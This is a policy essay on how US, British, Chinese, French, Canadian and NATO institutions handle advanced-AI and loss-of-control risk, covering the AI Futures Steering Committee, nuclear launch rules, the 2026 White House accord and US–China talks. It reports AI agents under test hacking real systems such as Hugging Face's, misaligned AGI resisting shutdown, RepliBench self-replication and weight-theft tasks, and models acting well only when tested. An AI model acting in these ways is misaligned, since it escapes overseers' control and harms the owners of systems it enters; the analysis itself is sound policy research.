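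In his written testimony, Mitre warned that a misaligned AGI might resist being turned off, citing in a footnote Yoshua Bengio's 2023 testimony to another Senate subcommittee. This is a rare case in which an argument can be traced from a researcher to a defence committee. When Mitre spoke, he still described an AI that breaks out and acts beyond human control, but he left out misalignment and the resistance to being turned off, perhaps only because he was short of time.

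The setting also favoured adoption. Rounds had called the hearing to discuss how AI could improve the Pentagon's cyber capabilities, and the other two witnesses came from Scale AI and Cohere, which sell AI to governments. Dan Tadross of Scale AI told senators that the Chinese military had issued 81 contracts to language model companies in the first half of 2024, and he urged the Pentagon to adopt an "implementation-first" mindset. Only two senators were listed as present, Rounds and Jacky Rosen. Rosen spoke of "a new world without guardrails", but she too wanted the armed forces to have AI.

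Mitre proposed little that a committee could vote on, but he suggested that the Pentagon check its next defence strategy against his five problems. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview from that May, he said that technologists were "a little out of their depth" on security, while many security people did not know where the technology might be going. He saw his job as bringing both groups to the same level. The hearing did some good by that standard, and Rounds took up AGI himself four months later.

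### The AI Futures Steering Committee

In July 2025, Senator Rounds proposed a bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI. That December, Congress enacted a version with a different committee name and other changes. The table compares the Senate bill with the enacted text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

| | Bill, July 2025 | Law, December 2025 |
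|---|---|---|
| Subject | AGI | AI more advanced than any that exists, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most mental tasks | None |
| First duty listed | Analyse progress towards AGI | Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such AI and reducing its risks |
| Safeguards | Ethical and policy guardrails | Ethical, policy and technical guardrails; a study of whether people can override AI |
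| Resources | Needs, including new kinds of funding such as loan guarantees | Needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Rounds had written mainly about who would get AGI first and how the Pentagon could adopt it. The final text has more about risk and human control, so in this case rewriting brought the measure closer to what people worried about loss of control want. But the final text also lost the definition of AGI, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's to explain the provision to readers. IBM's definition requires AI to match people at any task, which is much stricter than "most".

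The committee has impressive members but no staff or budget of its own. Writing in July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) pointed out in *The NDAA* that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027, and that busy members could hand the work to subordinates with less authority. As of 30 June, they had found no public sign that Hegseth had set up the committee by the legal deadline of 1 April. Congress did not require him to announce it, so he may have set it up quietly, but the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the committee's report.

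Congress set more demanding rules in the same act for AI that the Pentagon already uses. Section 1533 puts the chief digital and AI officer in charge of a team that must develop a standard method for assessing models by June 2027 and assess the major systems by January 2028. Team leaders must brief Congress within 30 days of each main milestone, while the steering committee has no such duty before its final report. Basumallik and colleagues add that section 1533 counts a system as major only if at least 500 people a year use it, and excludes systems still in research. The department's most powerful model could be excluded on both grounds.

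Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has tried to keep the steering committee's work going. In a March 2026 letter to Hegseth, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he asked for a briefing and suggested six subjects. They include China's leading developers, its security practices, its plans for self-improving AI, and ways to detect secret data centres. All six concern China, although Congress had told the committee to look first at the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI. Still, Banks may be the only member of Congress asking about the committee.

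Some members of the House want to give this work to a more permanent body. An amendment from June 2026 in the files of the House Rules Committee (2026) would make the Pentagon's AI office responsible for preparing the department for "artificial general intelligence and other forms of highly advanced artificial intelligence". That office has staff, a budget and no expiry date. Filing an amendment requests a vote but does not commit the House to anything.

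### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

The worry that a machine might start a nuclear war is much older than the debate about AGI, and it is a form of concern about loss of control that officials readily understand. American military policy already required a person to take part in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons when Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of such decisions. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out these decisions.

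Biden's officials had also included a ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions in the list of prohibited uses that accompanied the October 2024 memorandum. The list lapsed when Trump rescinded the memorandum. In July 2026 a Senate committee proposed language to bar AI from nuclear launch decisions, which would turn a policy into a legal prohibition. National security officials already understand the argument for this, and the command that runs the nuclear forces is already responsible for the issue. Almost everyone in the practitioners' survey also agreed with the argument.

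The proposal is still a committee's text, which has no force until both chambers pass the same bill and the president signs it. Rounds's bill shows how much can change before then. Legislators also had to settle other rules on military AI. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, while the Senate draft prescribes much of that policy in detail.

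Passing the ban would do little to prevent other kinds of loss of control. A president could comply with it fully while AI systems sort the warnings and rank the options he sees. The ban would also not cover systems that AI companies run themselves.

### How officials responded to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that developers were testing entered real computer systems outside the tests, including Hugging Face's. People who argue that AI poses long-term risks have often said that officials will take loss of control seriously once an incident occurs. To judge whether these incidents changed minds, we need to compare what the same people said or did before and after.

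In Congress, many of the strongest responses came from people who were already concerned. Senator Richard Blumenthal had discussed AGI at a hearing in 2024. In September 2026, according to a Politico report relayed by the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, he said that a runaway AI could threaten the Pentagon as it could any other organisation, and that the department had so far avoided its responsibility to assess the risk. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, though he had promoted it earlier, according to MeriTalk. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for new rules on AI development "without delay".

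Banks had raised most of the relevant questions two months before the incidents. He wrote to senior officials in May, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, apparently prompted by the model's abilities rather than by an accident. In the letter, included in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), he asked how the government could test for loss of control, what incidents companies should have to report, and what would happen if a company stopped cooperating with a voluntary agreement. In June, Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that he wanted federal testing to account for AI that improves itself without human help.

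Pentagon officials gave no public sign of changing course. On 23 September Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told an audience in Washington that any technology carries risks but that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Népszava reports that Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, called AI a race that the United States cannot lose. Both men spoke after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, so they may have been responding to him more than to the incidents. Stanley's objection applies to a slowdown by American companies alone, but not to Sanders's proposal that Trump negotiate a pause with Xi.

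The White House chose another voluntary scheme. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the four layers of checks that the companies accepted:

- controls on models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers
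- an internal team to make sure that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the company's board that hears from both

The companies also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *'President of the Unites States'*. That wording covers what happened in July, and it applies during training, before any customer has the model. It treats an AI acting outside human direction as a computer security problem, which companies already have staff and methods to address. Like the June memorandum's rule on controllability, the promise does not specify what happens with a much more capable system.

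The accord is not enforceable, and its signatories say only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its terms into law. Biden had also obtained voluntary promises from similar companies in 2023. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", and that he had earlier called fears about AI a "hoax". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

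Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group's charter gives it 120 days to report on the risks of AI and of too much regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. Banks had asked about this in May. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the Pentagon's steering committee must submit its own. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, sits on both bodies, so one report could draw on the other.

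Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, has publicly gone further than the accord. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he says that the government will not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own safety work, and describes outside audits that officials could verify. He opposes a general slowdown, arguing that other countries would carry on. Democrats were unimpressed by the new group, and Representative Lori Trahan objected that it had no mandate from Congress.

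The incidents seem to have changed the agenda more than anyone's basic position. Before July, the administration favoured voluntary testing, fast adoption and a lead over China, and it still did in October. But by then the president's own staff had taken up unintended hacking, audits and compulsory incident reports. Amodei's essay and the approaching midterm elections were also adding pressure, so the incidents do not fully explain the change.

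### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, describes "Super Intelligence" as the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications. The order does not apply to existing laws, contracts or grants. Crowell & Moring note that officials had 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress, and cite a poll in which 53 percent of respondents preferred the old term and 9 percent the new one.

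The armed forces complied quickly. In a message of 23 October, the Marine Corps told its staff to use the new term in official writing. It added that the term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI and that the rules on security, buying and responsible use had not changed. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Stanley said its mission was now to harness "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority.

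The office's work did not change. ExecutiveGov reports that its programmes, open tenders and partnerships continue. These include the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, for which the department gave Accenture an $821 million order in July. The Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" ideas on how to lay out the systems inside its next attack submarine. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

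The government's new vocabulary makes it harder to warn about superintelligence specifically. Banks's May letter raised the danger of companies building "artificial superintelligence", but an official replying today must use nearly the same word for an ordinary chatbot. Sanders wants to prohibit superintelligence, which now sounds like a plan to ban all AI. Writers can avoid the confusion by naming the ability they are worried about, as the Federation of American Scientists' panel in Washington suggested for AGI.

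The renaming also shows how fast the Pentagon can act on something the president wants. The office had a new name 45 days after the order. But more than six months after Trump signed the law that created the steering committee, nobody outside the government could tell whether the committee existed. Renaming an office is far easier than writing a policy on AGI, but setting up a committee whose members Congress has already listed is not very hard either.

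### Which arguments get through, and why

In these cases, concerns about misuse, cyberattacks and rivalry with China entered law and policy more easily than concerns about loss of control. The National Security Agency and Cyber Command already handle cyberattacks, and biological weapons have dedicated offices, so a warning about either goes to officials who already do that kind of work. No official had similar responsibility for loss of control of a company's model, and that concern advanced mostly where someone could present it as a hacking incident, a test of a model's abilities, or the old problem of nuclear command.

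An argument for slowing AI development can become an argument for speeding it up when policymakers adopt it. Safety researchers have long warned about AI systems that improve other AI systems, because people might lose the ability to follow or correct what is happening. Many of them see this as a reason to slow down. In his May letter, Banks describes the same development as a threshold that "America must reach" before China. He is consistent, since he also wants the government to test for loss of control, but a colleague who remembers only the race with China will ask for more speed.

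In other cases the translation did no harm, or helped. The enacted text on the steering committee contains more on oversight than the original bill did, and the accord's promise about unintended hacking is at least specific enough for an auditor to check. The effect depends largely on whether the new version keeps a task that someone worried about loss of control would want done.

Presidential preference is a strong alternative to the institutional explanation. Trump began removing Biden's AI policy within days of taking office, and his appointees renamed the AI Safety Institute. He has also ruled out federal regulation. His preferences probably explain why so many of the measures are voluntary, but not why Biden's officials had also put cyberattacks and weapons first in their tests, or why Biden's memorandum covered adoption at such length. Trump also signed the law that created the steering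 committee, though it was one section of a very large act.

Industry lobbying is harder to judge. Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon had two of the three seats at Rounds's hearing, and developers had already offered most of what they would do under the accord. But the industry is not united. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that Trump rejected federal regulation after some industry leaders had asked for it. Groups that favour safeguards also lobby, and *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the steering committee among the group's victories.

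Party affiliation only partly explains who takes AGI seriously. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also lists the steering committee in its *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA*. A Republican wrote the bill, and another Republican has pressed the Pentagon about it. Since July 2026 most of the public criticism of the administration has come from Democrats and from Sanders, an independent, but an opposition normally criticizes the administration, so this is weak evidence of a partisan divide over AGI.

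These explanations are largely compatible. Under either president, the habits of security institutions seem to shape which dangers officials recognise, while the president decides how forcefully the government responds. Five cases cannot prove this, and all five are well-known cases in which an argument got at least as far as a hearing. Warnings that never got that far might show a different pattern.

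| Case | Original argument | Recognised threat | Vehicle | Owner, staff and money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Advanced AI could cause catastrophe | Cyberattacks, weapons and AI acting maliciously on its own | Presidential memorandum | Several agencies, including the AI Safety Institute | Trump rescinded it in June 2026; some tasks continue under other laws and orders |
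| AI Safety Institute, from 2023 | Someone independent should test models before release | From 2025, "demonstrable risks" and foreign AI | Commerce Department decision | Permanent staff; up to $10 million in 2024 | Testing continues under a new name, with less emphasis on loss of control |
| Senate hearing, March 2025 | AGI poses five security problems, including loss of control | Cyber conflict and competition with China | Testimony | None | No direct result; the chairman wrote a bill on AGI four months later |
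| AI Futures Steering Committee, December 2025 | The Pentagon should prepare for AGI | Rivals' AI, and human control of military AI | Section 1535 of the defence act | Very senior members; no staff or budget of its own | No public sign of it by 30 June 2026; report due 31 January 2027 |
| Nuclear launch language, July 2026 | A machine must not be able to start a nuclear war | Loss of human control over nuclear weapons | Senate committee text | Existing nuclear command | A proposal, with no force unless Congress enacts it |

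## How Britain, China and other states treat the same question

Congress's late budgets and President Trump's dislike of regulation help to explain how Washington handles long-term AI risk, but neither applies to the Chinese army or the British Ministry of Defence. If those institutions also put most of their effort into AI they can use soon, part of the explanation must be something that defence organisations share.

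### Britain divides the work between departments

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a task force with £100 million of initial funding, far more than Congress gave its American counterpart. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, using access that developers grant voluntarily.

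Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all forms of misuse. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the institute would gain a team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

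A Labour government made this change four months before Trump's commerce secretary renamed the American institute. British ministers may have wanted to please the new Trump administration, but the preference for focusing on threats with a human culprit is evidently not limited to one party or country.

The British kept loss of control in the remit more openly than the Americans did. In a statement from the same day as Kyle's letter, republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers cited a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

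The institute's later work matched that statement. In April 2025 its researchers published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that an AI would need to master to copy itself and survive without permission, such as obtaining computing power and stealing its own model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups. The researchers concluded that no model they tested posed a credible threat of copying itself, though models have improved a great deal since. That July, the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

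Meanwhile, the Ministry of Defence was working to speed up its purchases. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, led by former NATO secretary general George Robertson, called for much greater use of AI and autonomy in the conventional forces. It recommended building a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors with weapons, spending at least a tenth of the equipment budget on novel technologies each year, and signing contracts for commercial technology within three months. The government accepted all 62 recommendations, and its Defence Industrial Strategy that September kept the push for quick contracts. These measures closely resemble Hegseth's orders, although the two governments have very different politics.

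The ministry also has a safety directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from November 2024, which makes named people responsible for the risks of the AI the ministry develops and uses. But like the Pentagon, the ministry is not responsible for an experimental model on a company's own servers, the kind the AI Security Institute examines.

Placing future-risk work outside the defence ministry protects it in some ways. Commanders who urgently need drones cannot take money from the institute's testing, and researchers can spend years on a problem without being moved to a new military posting. The institute can also deal with AI companies as a scientific body rather than a prospective customer.

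The drawback is that the institute's findings have to reach another department before they can affect a weapon. If its testers discovered that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, they could warn ministers and the developer, but they could not order the Ministry of Defence to stop using the model. Silicon Republic's *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025) reports that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research arm, so it at least has a way to pass on such a warning.

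The ministry's priorities could also influence the UK institute by that route. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that the partnership marked a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. AI Now thinks such models could endanger national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. The UK institute's research on self-copying AI is evidence that defence work had not displaced its older concerns in 2025, but it provides little evidence of how much influence those concerns have inside the ministry.

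### What the Chinese army is trying to buy

Chinese leaders describe modernising the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in three stages. Mechanisation brings in advanced machinery, informatisation adds networks and data, and "intelligentisation" adds AI. The PLA is working on the last two together. Its doctrine is to paralyse an opponent by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that coordinate the opponent's forces. Commanders want AI to find those weak points and help them act on the information faster.

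Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined what this means in practice. The three work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024 in which the PLA invited companies to bid for work, then read a large subset closely. The army asked for, among other things:

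- software that predicts social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data
- a system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne devices at once, over distances of more than 200 miles
- tools to detect American ships and submarines
- programs that create deepfakes and programs that detect them
- a way to test encryption, including a method that the Japanese government used until 2013, perhaps in order to read old intercepted messages

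Most of the budgets were small, and the deadlines were often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying many things cheaply and expects some to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They also think the PLA has a special reason to want software that advises commanders, because its leaders doubt their own officers' judgement. Such software could be dangerous in a crisis if officers rely on it too heavily.

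The PLA hoped to reach commercial firms that had not worked with it before, but its older suppliers still do best. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analyses 2,857 notices of contracts the PLA awarded in the same two years. The winners included 1,560 organisations, but state-owned companies and defence research institutions took eleven of the top fifteen places. Many requests for bids also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest firms.

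China's military is not subject to the American budget process, yet it also seeks products that suppliers can deliver within months. This suggests that the budget process only partly explains the Pentagon's attention to near-term AI. However, the comparison is biased because militaries invite bids for things that can be made, so procurement notices will contain little long-range thinking. Someone who read only the Pentagon's tenders would also miss its AI Futures Steering Committee.

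### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI or wide use

Some American analysts believe that China is racing to build AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), by William Hannas and colleagues at CSET, makes a more detailed case for this view. It describes Chinese work on several routes to general AI, including brain-inspired computing and links between brains and machines. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has named AGI as his company's goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive went further and spoke of superintelligence.

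The other reading is that Beijing mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. On this reading, China resembles the marathoners in Webster's scheme, and the United States would be racing a country with a different goal if it launched a crash programme.

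Part of the disagreement over whether China's leaders are pursuing AGI is about translation. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The first translation suggests that the party leadership is committed to AGI, while the second suggests that it is interested in products like ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier.

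The official plans fit the second reading better, because they set targets for using AI but none for AGI. The companies' ambitions are still hard to dismiss as talk, because they are training increasingly capable models. The PLA could benefit from their success without directing it. Probasco and colleagues found military requests for DeepSeek's models, much as the Pentagon buys from American companies whose stated aim is AGI. Neither reading excludes a secret state programme, which would be unlikely to invite public bids.

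### What Chinese officials write about losing control

Chinese civilian authorities have discussed loss of control over AI more bluntly than the Pentagon. In September 2024 a national cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that listed the risks that AI could copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. Early in 2025 the government added AI to its national emergency plan, which also covers events such as earthquakes and epidemics. In a 2021 paper on military AI, written for a United Nations weapons conference, China argued that people must keep control of weapons that use AI.

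These texts show that the idea has reached Chinese officials, but their terms can be ambiguous. "Secure and controllable" has long been a Chinese policy phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and the party also wants control over what chatbots tell citizens. An official who calls for controllable AI may therefore mean something quite different from a researcher worried about superintelligence. None of these documents includes guidance for a Chinese commander on what to do if an AI agent escapes from a military network.

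Public texts about the PLA vary in how much they reveal. Diplomatic papers are written for foreign readers. Articles in military journals are closer to a professional debate, though their writers may be scholars with no part in decisions. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) links to an earlier CSET review of dozens of such articles, Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Bresnick found that Chinese experts had doubts about the PLA's data, sensors and networks, and about how far soldiers could trust AI in war. Their candour makes the articles more believable than speeches about world-class forces, but experts who want bigger research budgets have a motive to stress shortcomings.

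Procurement notices are probably the best public source on what the army wants, because a buyer who misleads bidders will get the wrong product. They are much less informative about what the army has, since Probasco and colleagues don't know which requests led to working systems, and their collection excludes classified projects. Other researchers will also have trouble checking the quotations, because the notices are no longer online and CSET withholds references to individual documents, which it considers too sensitive.

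### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, AI returned to the agenda in an unlikely setting, a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Communist Party owns the newspaper, so it is a good source for what Beijing wants to say in public.

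Trump and Xi met in Washington that week and agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The talks (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
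| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | No major military operation without a person involved | AI should always remain under human control |

The US and Chinese texts from September are nearly identical apart from their name for the technology. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use the term "SI", but the Chinese announcement kept "AI". This difference in wording has no practical consequences yet.

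The November difference is more serious. The American version comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in a television interview that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but does not mention armed forces.

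Even the American version doesn't specify what a person has to do. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether someone must confirm each strike. An officer who authorises an attack by 80 drones and then watches them choose their targets has certainly been involved. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The nuclear understanding of 2024 covered far fewer decisions, but it was easier to interpret.

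Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes. Neither side seems to have publicised any exchange on AI in November other than the leaders' meeting, so it is unclear whether officials also held the session they had promised.

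The incident channel is the part most relevant to loss of control. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wished for such a line to Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an alert might follow when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher bar, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a foreign website without doing damage would prompt a call under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

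Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The officials who have spoken for the dialogue come from a treasury and a commerce ministry. The two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but they announced this separately. If an unidentified AI agent entered a nuclear command network, officials would have to decide within minutes whether to use the AI channel or the military one.

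### France, Canada and NATO

France keeps work on future risk closer to its security institutions than Britain does. In 2024 the armed forces ministry created an agency for defence AI (AMIAD), with about €300 million a year to build and field systems. In January 2025 the government set up a separate institute, INESIA, to evaluate AI models and study their safety. INESIA coordinates existing laboratories and agencies, and reports to the economy ministry and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister and coordinates security policy across government. A worrying test result would therefore reach an office that can call the armed forces to a meeting, though INESIA is too new for anyone to judge how well this works.

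Canada's arrangement is closer to Britain's. Its defence department published a strategy in 2024 for becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030. In November 2024, the government put a new AI safety institute, with C$50 million over five years, under the industry department. The Privy Council Office, which co-organised the Ottawa workshop, is not part of either department.

NATO focuses mostly on AI its members can use together. Its 2021 strategy contains one principle that bears on loss of control, "governability", which requires that operators be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Members revised the strategy in 2024 to account for generative AI and improve shared testing. In March 2025 the alliance bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its military headquarters. The purchase took six months from stating the need to signing the contract, which NATO called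 one of the fastest in its history. Being able to switch off a targeting program is a reasonable safeguard for that program, but it would be little help against an AI that had copied itself onto other people's computers.

| | Who owns deployment | Who owns future risk | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Department of War and intelligence agencies | Temporary steering committee in the Pentagon; testing centre in the Commerce Department | Presidential orders; officials who sit on several bodies |
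| Britain | Ministry of Defence | AI Security Institute, in the science department | Partnership with the defence research laboratory |
| China | People's Liberation Army | Civilian regulators and standards bodies, in public at least | Xi, who leads both the party and the military commission |
| France | Armed forces ministry, through AMIAD | INESIA | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat |
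| Canada | Department of National Defence | AI safety institute, in the industry department | Privy Council Office |
| NATO | Allied headquarters and member states | Mostly member states | Shared principles and testing |

In all five countries, civilians do much of the public work on future risk. The United States is unusual because it has also ordered its defence department to study AGI, which gives the Pentagon a stronger formal duty to think about it than the British or French defence ministry has. Formal responsibility is only a rough guide to influence. The entry for China is the least certain in the table because the army may have its own unpublished arrangements.

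### Intelligence services

The evidence is thinnest for intelligence services. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published an assessment of how AI would change cyber threats that looked ahead only to 2027. Such public papers help companies protect their networks, so their short range may reflect what those readers need. Classified assessments could look much further ahead.

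In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke publicly about future AI systems that might escape human oversight. He said he was not predicting a film plot, but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm such a system could do, even if it never intended any. Intelligence analysts supposedly struggle to recognise threats like this, which have no enemy behind them. McCallum did not compare the risk with the spies and terrorists who took up most of his speech, and MI5 has not published how much staff or money it gives the subject. China's intelligence services publish far less about their planning, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese counterpart has reached the same view.
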